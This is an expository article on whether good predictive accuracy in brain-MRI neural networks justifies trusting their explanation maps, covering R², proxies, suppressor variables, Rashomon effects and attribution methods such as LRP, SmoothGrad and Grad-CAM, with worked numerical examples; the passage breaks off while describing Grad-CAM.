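# Predictive performance and the faithfulness of explanations in brain-imaging models

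## Predicting a brain measure and explaining the prediction

A deep neural network can take a scan of a person's head and predict a measure such as the volume of one brain structure or the person's age. The prediction depends on millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them which parts of the scan mattered. Researchers therefore run an explanation method on the trained network. It scores every part of the scan for its role in the prediction, and software displays the scores over the scan as a map. Neuroscientists use these maps to look for regions that change with age or disease, and clinicians hope to use them to check a prediction before acting on it. Both uses depend on the map being right. Researchers usually report the accuracy of the network's predictions alongside a map, but that accuracy does not measure how well the map explains them.

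### The scan, the measure and the network

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make images of soft tissue. A structural MRI scan shows anatomy, whereas a functional scan tracks activity over time. The image is a block of small cubes, or voxels, each with one brightness value. In the standard one-millimetre grid that brain researchers use, the block measures 182 by 218 by 182 voxels, or about 7.2 million values per person. The scanner's settings determine what brightness represents. In a T1-weighted scan, white matter is bright, grey matter is darker and fluid is nearly black, which makes the scan suitable for measuring anatomy. A T2 FLAIR scan suppresses the signal from fluid, so damaged patches of white matter stand out.

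UK Biobank, a British health research database, has the largest collection of such scans. It recruited 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 and began piloting whole-body imaging in 2014, according to *World's largest human imaging project hits milestone of 100,000 body scans*, a news report from the IET, a British engineering institution. UK Biobank scanned its 100,000th volunteer in July 2025. Its MRI scans cover the brain, heart and abdomen, and it lists 3,000 participants with a second set of images.

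In the central experiment on this subject, reported in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), Siegel, Cole and colleagues used about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict targets whose location in the brain they already knew, then compared the maps from several explanation methods with that location. Two of the most widely used methods did badly, while a simpler one, SmoothGrad, nearly always ranked the right region among its top three, whether the networks predicted the target well or poorly.

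Most of those targets started out as imaging-derived phenotypes (IDPs), which are numbers that standard software computes from a scan. One program outlines and measures the structures deep in the brain, and another divides the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into named areas. Siegel and colleagues worked with two lists of IDPs, one with 99 measures of the deep structures and the other with 444 measures of the cortex. They picked ten targets, including the volume of the left caudate (a curved structure near the brain's centre), the mean brightness of the left putamen beside it, the thickness of the right postcentral gyrus (a fold of cortex that handles touch) and the surface area of the left gyrus rectus, above the eye sockets.

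Software can already measure the volume of the caudate, but training a network to predict it is useful for testing explanations. Because the volume is a property of the caudate itself, an experimenter knows beforehand that a good map should highlight that region, provided that a correction first removes the variation that the caudate shares with the rest of the brain.

The network is convolutional. It slides small filters over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. For a brain scan the filters are small cubes, which is why the network is called "3D". The last layer reduces the result to one number. Siegel and colleagues used a common 50-layer design, ResNet-50, and for the deep structures they divided 45,760 people at random into 36,608 for training, 4,576 for choosing settings and 4,576 for the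 final test. The starting weights contain no information about the target. At each training step the network makes predictions for eight scans, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the mean squared difference from the true values. After 150,000 steps each training scan has passed through the network about 33 times. The only feedback in training is the size of the error, with no information about where the caudate is.

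### What R² measures

Predictive performance means how well a trained network does on people outside its training set. For a numerical target the usual score is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a person's measured value, ŷ the network's prediction for that person and ȳ the average over everyone in the test set. The top of the fraction adds up the squared errors, and the bottom adds up how far people differ from the average in the first place. Take four people with invented caudate volumes, whose average is 3.6 millilitres:

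| Person | Measured (ml) | Predicted (ml) | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| C | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | 0.12 | 0.80 |

R² is 1 − 0.12/0.80, or 0.85. A network that predicted 3.6 for everyone would score 0, because its errors would equal the distances from the average. A worse network would score below 0.

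On the ten single-region targets, Siegel and colleagues report R² values from 0.27, for the thickness of a small fold in the insula, to 0.88, for the volume of the caudate. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the target. This is about 0.35 standard deviations for the caudate and about 0.85 for the insular fold, which is only modestly better than guessing the average every time.

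Here, a target is difficult if R² stays low for a given network and amount of data. A companion paper that Siegel and colleagues attach to the main study attributes the low scores for cortical thickness and area to noisier measurements. The network could in principle still predict these measures well, including their errors, because the software computed each one from a scan of the same brain, but the software's errors are hard to learn in practice.

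When the target is a label, the usual score is accuracy, the share of people the network classifies correctly. Like R², accuracy needs a baseline. In two of the tasks that Siegel and colleagues built, the network sorted people into a larger and a smaller group with accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80. The larger group held about three quarters of the people, so a network that put everyone in that group would have scored about 0.75.

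### Four questions about one map

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution map as an array with the same dimensions as the input, which one can lay over the input to show an explanation of the prediction. For a brain scan, the map has one score per voxel. Other authors call it a "saliency map" or "heatmap". Each map covers one prediction about one person, though researchers often average many of them into a group map. The meaning of a high score depends on the explanation method, but every method produces a map, even when the network has learned nothing.

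In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe a chain in which a model approximates a phenomenon and an explanation approximates the model. They write it f ← h* ← g*, where each arrow points from the approximation to what it approximates. In the caudate example, f is the true relation between a person's brain and the volume of the caudate, h* is the trained network, and g* is the map. People often confuse four questions that concern different parts of this chain.

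Predictive performance concerns the link between h* and f. Oh and Jin call a model that predicts well "reliable", and R² on new people is one way to measure this.

Confidence is how sure a model is about a particular case. A classifier usually attaches a probability to each label, and it can attach 99% to a label that is wrong. A network with an excellent R² can also make an unreliable prediction when the patient's movement has blurred the scan. The companion paper to the study by Siegel and colleagues describes the spread of R² across its targets as a range of "varying conditions of model confidence". But R² measures performance across thousands of test cases taken together, and these networks return a single number for each scan, with no indication of certainty. If an explanation method still finds the right region on a target with an R² of 0.27, that is evidence about difficult targets,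 but not about what happens to the map when a network is unsure about an individual patient, because varying the target does not isolate that uncertainty.

A map is faithful if it accurately shows what the model used, so faithfulness concerns the link between g* and h*. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, require an explanation to make sense to a human user and to accurately reflect the actual predictive model. Only the second requirement is faithfulness. Some authors, including Yang, Du and Hu (2019) in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, call it fidelity. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs chosen so that only the wolves stood in snow. The classifier had good accuracy,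 but it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and the explanation marked the snow in the background. That map made no sense as an account of wolves, but it exposed the classifier's fault because it was faithful.

The remaining question, which spans the whole chain from g* to f, is whether what the model used matters in the brain. A faithful map can fail here in two ways. It can mark something that predicts the target only by an accident of how the data were assembled, as the snow did, or it can leave out tissue that matters. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that reaches its best performance using only a few regions, such as those in the medial temporal lobe. The disease affects other regions too, but a faithful map would leave them blank because the classifier did not use them.

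### Good predictions as a reason to trust the map

The argument from good predictions to a trustworthy map usually stays implicit. Its first premise is that a network that predicts well must use parts of the scan that carry information about the target. Its second is that the map marks the parts the network uses. The conclusion is that the marked parts carry information about the target. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, describe this conclusion as an assumption on which the promise of the whole field rests. They question it because a feature might also score highly by being visually prominent or by helping to cancel noise elsewhere. A high R² supports the first premise but not the second, which is the claim that the map is faithful.

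Even careful researchers rely on the connection between predictive performance and faithful explanations. In the supplement to their study, Siegel and colleagues list R² and accuracy for every task and call these metrics "a quantitative foundation for interpreting model behavior and explanation quality". This does little harm in their case because they also test the maps against known locations, but most users of explanation methods have no such test.

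A related practice may help explain the habit. Yang and colleagues describe several studies that graded explanations by AUC, a standard score for how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. In one study, the explanation was a set of decision rules that was itself the classifier. In another, it was a set of decision trees that stood in for a neural network. Grading rules and trees by their predictions is reasonable because they can make predictions on new data. An attribution map makes no predictions, so the only predictive score available is the network's own. Yang and colleagues caution that a model's predictive power need not equal the quality of its explanation unless the model is itself interpretable.

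*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) screened 1,488 records and reviewed 75 studies that applied explanation methods, broadly defined, to neural networks for brain images. In 26 of the studies, the researchers did not validate the explanations. In another 31, they validated them only qualitatively, often by comparing the highlighted regions with regions reported in earlier papers. The remaining 18 compared the explanations quantitatively with some form of ground truth. Of the 75 studies, 62 did not examine whether the explanations stayed stable when conditions such as the training data or the network's settings changed.

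Of the 75 studies, 57 gave no figure for how well the map agreed with any form of ground truth, although several of them did measure how stable their maps were. These counts do not prove that those studies relied on accuracy instead. Results from the other 18 also need careful interpretation. Munroe and colleagues classify them under biological validity, meaning agreement with the true biological or pathological process. Some of the studies, for example, took people who went on to develop Alzheimer's disease, subtracted the later scan from the earlier one, and compared the explanation with the change that had occurred. This comparison tests the network and the explanation method together. If the map disagrees with the disease, the explanation method may be at fault, or it may be correctly showing that the network used something else.

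The habit is still partly sensible. A network that has learned nothing about the caudate cannot produce a map of where the information about it lies, except by luck. If the network predicts the average for everyone, no voxel affects the prediction, so a faithful map is blank. If its predictions vary but are unrelated to the true values, a faithful map shows what drives the variation, which does not help anyone who wants to know about the caudate. Munroe and colleagues describe a study of brain tumours that fits this reasoning. The maps centred on the tumour when the network classified the scan correctly and showed no clear pattern when it failed, although the researchers judged this by eye.

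An R² near zero is a good reason to discard a map as evidence about the target. A high R² removes that reason, but it doesn't show which parts of the scan the prediction came from, because it is calculated only from the measured and predicted values.

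## How equally accurate models come to use different parts of the brain

Two networks that predict the same measure equally well could have very different explanation maps even if both maps were faithful, showing exactly which parts of the scan each network had used. This can happen because different regions carry much of the same information, so a network can learn to rely on one or another. A network can also improve its predictions by using a region that carries no information about the target.

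### Predicting one region from another

The hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is important for memory, shrinks with age, and faster in Alzheimer's disease. The ventricles, fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, grow as the tissue around them shrinks. Someone who knows the size of a person's ventricles can therefore make a fair guess at the volume of the hippocampus. This makes the ventricles a proxy, a feature outside the region of interest that predicts the target because the two are correlated. The ventricles are also large and stand out sharply from the surrounding tissue, so a network may learn to measure them more easily than the hippocampus.

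Other regions can serve as proxies for the hippocampus, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that every regional measure has a variance of 1, half from a factor that all regions share and half from the region alone. Any two measures then have a correlation of 0.5, and predicting the hippocampus from one other region gives an R² of 0.5², or 0.25. Averaging k other regions cancels much of the variation specific to each and raises R² to 0.5 × k/(k + 1), which is 0.45 for nine regions. A network could reach that score even if the hippocampus were removed from every scan. A network that measures the hippocampus imprecisely can also improve its predictions by using other regions, which is why Siegel and colleagues removed the shared variation from their targets before testing any maps.

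Proxies matter in the same way when the target is a diagnosis. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained one network design on eight versions of the same T1-weighted scans, 990 from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. One version was the full scan, including the skull and scalp, and another was a copy from which software had removed everything outside the brain, a common step called skull-stripping. The other six were black-and-white copies of these two, made at three brightness thresholds set as percentages of the typical brightness of white matter. Voxels above the threshold became white and all others black. At the lowest threshold, the skull-stripped copy is close to a silhouette of the brain.

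For each version, Tinauer and colleagues planned 30 training runs, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. They left out the runs that failed to converge. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Brightness | Full scan | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Binarised at 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Binarised at 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
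| Binarised at 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The table only partly supports Tinauer and colleagues' description of accuracy as stable across the versions. Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points on the original scans. Among the skull-stripped versions, binarising lowered accuracy by at most three and a half points, and did not lower it at all at the highest threshold. After correction for multiple testing, 120 of 600 comparisons with the skull-stripped original remained significant, and only 13 of these involved the skull-stripped binarised copies.

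The accuracies do not depend on any explanation method. They show that a network can classify these scans about as well from shapes alone as from the full range of brightness. The network trained on normal skull-stripped scans may still have used brightness, because a network doesn't always rely on information that would be enough for its prediction.

To find out what the networks used, Tinauer and colleagues made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the voxels. The scores lay mostly along the tissue boundary. With the middle threshold, the maps also began to mark the ventricles, and with the highest, the hippocampus as well.

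Two versions of the scans gave nearly equal accuracy but different maps. Accuracy was 78.0% for the full scans binarised at the highest threshold and 81.6% for the skull-stripped originals, with only seven significant differences between them. Yet the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.23, and the highest-scoring voxels hardly overlapped. Maps for the skull-stripped binarised copies were closer to those for the skull-stripped originals, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.58. The maps are weaker evidence than the accuracies because they were made with LRP, one of the two widely used methods that did badly in tests by Siegel and colleagues.

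Tinauer and colleagues call the use of the brain's outline a shortcut. The outline carries information about Alzheimer's disease because patients lose brain tissue, but other conditions and normal aging also shrink the brain. A network that relies on the outline could be as accurate in this sample as one that measures the hippocampus, but it could do much worse on patients whose brains have shrunk for another reason.

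The same group found a closer match in accuracy with a different type of image. R2* maps are MRI images whose values rise with the concentration of iron in grey matter. In Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, one network received skull-stripped R2* maps and was 77.0% accurate. Another received the full images, with an extra training term that rewarded it for using voxels inside the brain, and was 75.9% accurate. The first network's LRP maps depended more on the outline and volume of the brain. The second's highlighted the basal ganglia, deep structures where patients with Alzheimer's disease often have more iron. The extra term favoured the whole brain, not the basal ganglia in particular. The sample had only 452 scans, and accuracy varied by five or six points between runs, so the study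 could have missed a modest true difference in performance.

The way researchers assemble a sample can also create proxies. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, classified 100 patients with Alzheimer's disease (average age 77) and 336 healthy people (average age 44). Their model first estimates how the disease changes each voxel, then works backwards from a scan to a diagnosis. When they included each person's age in the model, its accuracy was 0.881 and its map of the disease effect highlighted the hippocampus. When they left age out, accuracy was 0.874, but the map largely showed the effects of ageing. Both versions did better than the 0.77 that calling everyone healthy would have scored, and the difference of 0.007 between them did not reflect how much the map had changed.

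### Different weights, equal accuracy

Because of proxies, training can produce equally accurate models that use different inputs. A linear model multiplies each voxel by a weight and adds up the results. If two voxels always have the same brightness, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all give the same predictions. Perfect maps of the first two models would each mark only one voxel, but not the same one. Real voxels are rarely identical, but many are similar enough that the predictions barely differ. A scan also has millions of voxels, far more than any brain-imaging study has people, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well.

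Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Mauri and colleagues demonstrated it by training linear models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 UK Biobank participants. They forced one model's weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles and restricted another model to a single hemisphere. Each model's average error stayed within 6% of an unrestricted model's. A perfect map would be blank outside the box for the first model and over half the brain for the second. Because the zeros are visible in the weights, this result needs no explanation method and so avoids the doubts about LRP.

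Mauri and colleagues imposed the difference on purpose, which leaves open how far models diverge when nobody forces them to. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied this with ordinary benchmark data instead of brain scans. They used three datasets of numerical features and two of small images. For each dataset and batch size they trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in chance: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They kept the networks whose accuracy came within a set tolerance of the best. For pairs that gave an input the same label, they then compared the k features that scored highest in each map:

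overlap = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k

Two maps with the same top features have an overlap of 1. If the top tenth of each map were chosen at random, the overlap would be 0.1 on average. Different starting weights generally gave less overlap than different orders or dropout. This difference was clear for the numerical datasets and much weaker for the images. Apicella and colleagues used a different type of network for each kind of data, so they could not tell whether the data or the network caused the contrast.

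They also varied the accuracy tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For the image datasets, the overlap hardly changed, so choosing networks closer in accuracy did not make their maps more alike. The networks also disagreed on individual images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, up to about half the test images received different labels from at least two networks of near-equal accuracy.

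Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, estimated how often such disagreements occur when models give the same prediction. The study used 24 tabular datasets and scored the features with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. Thackshanaramana counted a disagreement as substantial when the correlation between two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. Across all pairings of four tree-based models and one linear model, 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons showed substantial disagreement. For pairs of one tree-based and one linear model, the figure was 55.6%. In a smaller comparison that included neural networks, 34.4% of the pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially, compared with 10.0% of the pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% of the pairs of linear models. Thackshanaramana attributes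 the high figure for neural networks to their sensitivity to starting weights and the order of training.

These percentages do not carry over directly to brain scans. The models predicted the same labels but with different probabilities, and SHAP may have added to the disagreement between their explanations. Brain maps also have a spatial layout that tables lack, so two maps can mark different voxels in the same caudate and still lead a neuroscientist to the same conclusion, whereas two models that rank age and income differently give different explanations.

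More data can reduce the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found on five public datasets that SHAP explanations from equally good models varied widely with fewer than 128 samples and gradually converged as the sample grew. Researchers call such agreement feature-importance reliability when the models are fit to different groups of people. Even with a large sample, though, equally accurate models can use different parts of the brain. Mauri and colleagues had 2,600 people, about twenty times 128, and their models still did not need information from most of the brain.

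### A useful input with no information about the target

Most of the differences described so far involve regions that carry some information about the target. A network can also improve its predictions by using a region that carries none to cancel noise in another region. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

Let Y be the target and N some noise that has nothing to do with it. Y and N are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Input A is Y − N, and input B is N. A model that adds the two inputs predicts perfectly, since (Y − N) + N = Y. Four people, one for each combination of Y and N, are enough to show this:

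| Person | Y | N | A = Y − N | B = N | A + B | A/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

B is useless by itself. Of the two people with B = 1, one has Y = 1 and the other has Y = −1, and the same is true of the two with B = −1, so the correlation between B and Y is 0. A is useful but noisy. The last column shows the best linear prediction from A alone, which is A multiplied by Cov(A, Y)/Var(A), or 1/2. Its squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. The squared distances of Y from its average add up to 4, so R² is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Including B with the same weight as A raises R² to 1.

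A perfect explanation of the model A + B marks both inputs, because changing either by one unit changes the prediction by one unit. This map is faithful to the model but misleading about where the information about Y lies. The map of the weaker model, A/2, correctly marks only A. The model that predicts better therefore has the more misleading map, even though both explanations are perfect.

Head size could act as B in a brain scan. Suppose a disease shrinks the hippocampus but is unrelated to head size. People with small heads tend to have a small hippocampus, so a low hippocampal volume may be due to disease or just a small head. A network that also measures the skull can tell the two apart. A faithful map will then mark the skull, even though the disease does not affect it.

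B can help predict Y even though the two are unrelated. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression through collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as A, which depends on both Y and N. Two unrelated causes can become related once we know the value of their common effect. In the table, persons 1 and 4 both have A = 0, so A cannot distinguish them, but B then gives the value of Y exactly.

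Suppressors also increase the number of equally accurate models. If a third input C is another copy of N, then A + B and A + C both predict Y perfectly, as does any weighted average of the two. A perfectly faithful map marks B for the first model and C for the second, although neither input is related to Y.

### Whether an explanation should mark a suppressor

Stefan Haufe, who co-authored the study by Siegel and colleagues, has long argued that an explanation of A + B should not mark B. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), he and his colleagues use a criterion called the statistical association property, which an explanation method has if it marks only inputs that are statistically associated with the target. They point out that several popular methods lack this property because they systematically mark suppressors.

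Their reasons concern how people use explanations. A marked suppressor may conflict with what an expert knows about the disease. A counterfactual explanation, which shows what change to the input would change the prediction, may alter B, even though altering B does not affect Y in the real world. Someone looking for confounders, such as age in the Alzheimer's sample, first has to know which features are associated with the target, and a method that marks suppressors cannot show this.

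For linear models, Haufe and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2014. It converts the weights w into a pattern a:

a = Σw / Var(ŷ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and ŷ is the model's prediction. In the example, Var(A) is 2, Var(B) is 1 and Cov(A, B) is −1. For the model A + B both weights are 1, so the two entries of Σw are:

- for A: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1
- for B: (−1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0

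The prediction equals Y, so its variance is 1 and the pattern is (1, 0). The formula keeps A and removes B, as Haufe and colleagues intended. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses almost the same example, with the sign of the noise reversed, to show why it is misleading to treat the weights as measures of importance.

Mauri and colleagues object that the pattern does not explain the model. They start from classical brain mapping, which estimates the effect of a target on each voxel from the slope of a line, Cov(voxel, target)/Var(target). The Haufe transformation has the same form, with the prediction in place of the target. This is because Σw is simply the covariance of each input with the prediction, so each entry of the pattern is:

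a for one input = Cov(input, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The weights affect this formula only through the prediction ŷ, so two models that make the same predictions for the same scans have the same pattern, however much their weights differ.

The weaker model in the example, with weights of ½ for A and 0 for B, illustrates the objection. Σw is (1, −½) and the variance of the prediction is ½, so the pattern is (2, −1). B has a score of −1 because the prediction, A/2, still contains N, even though the model does not use B and B has no association with Y. Yet the transformation gives B a score of zero for the stronger model, which does use it. For the weaker model, the transformation also fails the test that Haufe and colleagues set, because it measures association with the prediction, which may be a poor substitute for the target when the model predicts badly.

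Mauri and colleagues found the same problem on real scans. They applied the transformation to their two age models, one restricted to the box around the ventricles and the other to one hemisphere. The resulting patterns looked very similar to each other and to a map of the effect of age on the whole brain. Neither pattern showed that its model's weights were zero over large areas. Mauri and colleagues conclude that the technique "can be highly misleading" as an account of how a model makes its predictions.

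Neuroscientists still use the transformation for that purpose. In *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish self-identified African American and white American participants using patterns of connectivity between brain regions. They used the transformation to interpret the features the models had learned, and the resulting regional maps agreed well between two datasets, with a correlation of 0.73. If Mauri and colleagues are right, this agreement is evidence that the same connections are associated with the predictions in both datasets. It does not show that the two models used the same connections, because models with quite different weights could have produced the same agreement.

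*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) supports the objection on more general grounds. It argues that explanations should show how models with similar predictions differ, because the differences may determine which model is fair or safe to use. The Haufe transformation cannot show such differences between models whose predictions are identical.

Both sides accept the arithmetic. Mauri and colleagues agree that a model may give weight to an area only to remove unrelated variation, and their method keeps a map of the target's effect on the brain separate from the weights that make the prediction. They object to presenting that map as an account of the weights. An engineer checking whether a network will fail on skull-stripped scans needs to know that it uses the skull, while a neuroscientist looking for the effects of a disease needs to know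 that the skull is irrelevant, so no single score for B can meet both needs.

Haufe and colleagues favour looking only for association with the target. This criterion excludes suppressors but keeps proxies, which are also associated with the target, so it doesn't solve the problem of location either. For example, a pattern for hippocampal volume would mark the ventricles whether or not the network used them.

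The corrected targets that Siegel and colleagues built exclude proxies, but a network might still use a suppressor outside the target region. When Siegel and colleagues removed that region from the scans, R² fell to near zero, which suggests that nothing else in the scan predicts the target by itself. But removing A from the example has the same result, because B alone predicts nothing, even though half of the R² of the model A + B comes from B. Siegel and colleagues treat any score outside the target region as "verifiably spurious", but some of that score could be faithful if their networks used suppressors.

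## How explanation methods add errors of their own

Two explanation methods can also produce different maps from the same network and scan. The prediction is the same in both cases, so predictive performance gives no reason to prefer one map over the other.

### One network and two accounts of multiple sclerosis

Networks that predict age from a brain scan tend to overestimate the age of people with neurodegenerative diseases. Many researchers think this is because the networks respond to the damage as they would to ageing. One way to test this is to study multiple sclerosis (MS), in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres, because patients often have enlarged ventricles, as older people do. If large ventricles raise a network's age estimate, a faithful explanation map should give the ventricles more weight in patients than in healthy people of the same age.

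Siegel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict age from the T2 FLAIR scans of 26,686 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses. They applied it to scans of 142 patients with MS and of healthy controls of similar age, sex, education, income and genetic background. With each explanation method, they scored how much each voxel in a person's scan raised or lowered the predicted age. They kept only the scores for raising it and compared patients with controls voxel by voxel.

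LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the area around the lateral ventricles higher scores in MS patients than in controls, which suggests that the network treated the enlarged ventricles as a sign of ageing. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient gave the area lower scores in patients, which suggests that the network had learned to discount the enlargement, perhaps from people in the training data with undiagnosed MS. Siegel and colleagues trained a second network from different starting weights, with the scans in a different order, and the methods disagreed in the same way.

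Siegel and colleagues argue that the two accounts cannot both be true. A method that measures sensitivity could give a region a low score where one that measures contributions gives it a high score, because a region can contribute a lot to a prediction even when a further small change there would barely affect it. But this difference does not explain the split, because DeepLift measures contributions and still agreed with SmoothGrad, which measures sensitivity.

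### How each method computes its scores

A single unit of a network is enough to show most of the differences. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the total if this is positive and 0 if it is not, a rule known as ReLU. Suppose that its inputs A, B and C are 3, 2 and 2, and its weights are 1, 1 and −2. The contributions are then 3, 2 and −4, and the output is 1. The methods score the three inputs as follows:

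| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Input × Gradient, and LRP with its basic rule | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| DeepLift, with reference inputs 2, 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule (ε = 0.25) | 2.4 | 1.6 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |

**Gradient.** The score of voxel i is the slope of the prediction f with respect to the voxel's brightness:

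score_i = ∂f/∂x_i

A gradient map shows how fast the prediction would change if each voxel became slightly brighter. Using it as an explanation assumes that the slope at one scan represents how the network treats similar scans. But a deep network contains many ReLU units that switch on and off, so the slope can change abruptly between two nearly identical scans, which makes the map look speckled. Accurate networks have these units too, so good predictions do not remove the speckle.

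**SmoothGrad.** This method adds random noise to the scan several times and averages the gradients:

score_i = (1/N) Σ_n ∂f(x + g_n)/∂x_i

Here g_n is the noise in copy n. Siegel and colleagues used their software's default settings, 20 copies with a noise level of 0.1. If the speckle were independent from copy to copy, averaging 20 copies would shrink it by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. In practice some speckle remained, and they smoothed all their maps and cut off the low scores before grading them. SmoothGrad relies on the network behaving normally on a slightly noisy scan. The researcher chooses the noise level and the number of copies, which both affect the map but not the network's predictions.

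**Input × Gradient.** Multiplying the slope by the brightness turns a sensitivity into a contribution:

score_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

For the unit above, the scores add up to the output. The method implicitly compares the scan with one in which every voxel is zero, which makes sense only if zero means that something is absent. Siegel and colleagues object that zero brightness in a brain scan marks voxels outside the brain or faults in the image. The normalisation in their companion paper makes the comparison even stranger, because it moves the network's zero to a raw brightness of about 233. It subtracts 232.55 from every voxel and divides by 414.41, so a raw brightness of 0 becomes −0.56. A voxel with a raw brightness near 233 therefore scores almost nothing, however steep the slope. The brightness factor comes from the scan alone, so it does not depend on how well the network predicts.

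**DeepLift.** Here the researcher chooses the comparison. DeepLift divides up the difference between the prediction for the scan and the prediction for a reference scan:

Σ_i score_i = f(x) − f(reference)

For a unit that stays switched on, an input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its reference value. Input B scores 0 in the table because it equals its reference, although it contributes 2 to the total. Siegel and colleagues used the average T1-weighted scan of 10,000 people as the reference. A person's folds and ventricles never line up perfectly with such an average, so the map includes a pattern of differences that exists before the network processes the scan. They consider an average scan a makeshift choice, but using a large set of reference scans would have required too much computation.

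**LRP.** Relevance is the name for the score that LRP passes backwards through the network, beginning with the prediction itself. Let a_j be the activation of unit j in one layer, w_jk the weight from j to unit k in the next, and z_jk = a_j × w_jk the contribution of j to k. With the basic rule, each unit k hands its relevance back in proportion to those contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k) × R_k

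Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel in the denominator, which makes the scores enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the denominator. This loses some relevance at each step, and *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists the epsilon rule among the few rules that do not keep total relevance constant. The table uses a large ε to exaggerate the loss, which is a fifth of the relevance.

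The z-plus rule uses only the positive contributions, z⁺:

R_j = Σ_k (z⁺_jk / Σ_j′ z⁺_j′k) × R_k

Input C then scores 0, although changing C by one unit affects the output twice as much as changing A or B. The alpha-beta rule brings the negative contributions, z⁻, back in with a separate weight:

R_j = Σ_k (α × z⁺_jk / Σ_j′ z⁺_j′k − β × z⁻_jk / Σ_j′ z⁻_j′k) × R_k, with α − β = 1

Setting β to 0 gives the z-plus rule. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues chose this setting in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019), which introduced LRP to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from structural scans. They reasoned that a higher β could hide small damaged areas surrounded by healthy tissue, because healthy tissue counts against the diagnosis.

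These rules assume that positive and negative contributions should be treated differently. That suits finding a dog in a photograph, but in a regression a signal that lowers the prediction matters as much as one that raises it. LRP also distributes the whole prediction, whether or not it is right. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the network.

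**Grad-CAM.** Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM takes the grids A_k from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average slope of the prediction with respect to its cells, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero:

c_k = average of ∂f/∂A_k over all cells

map = max(0, Σ_k c_k × A_k)

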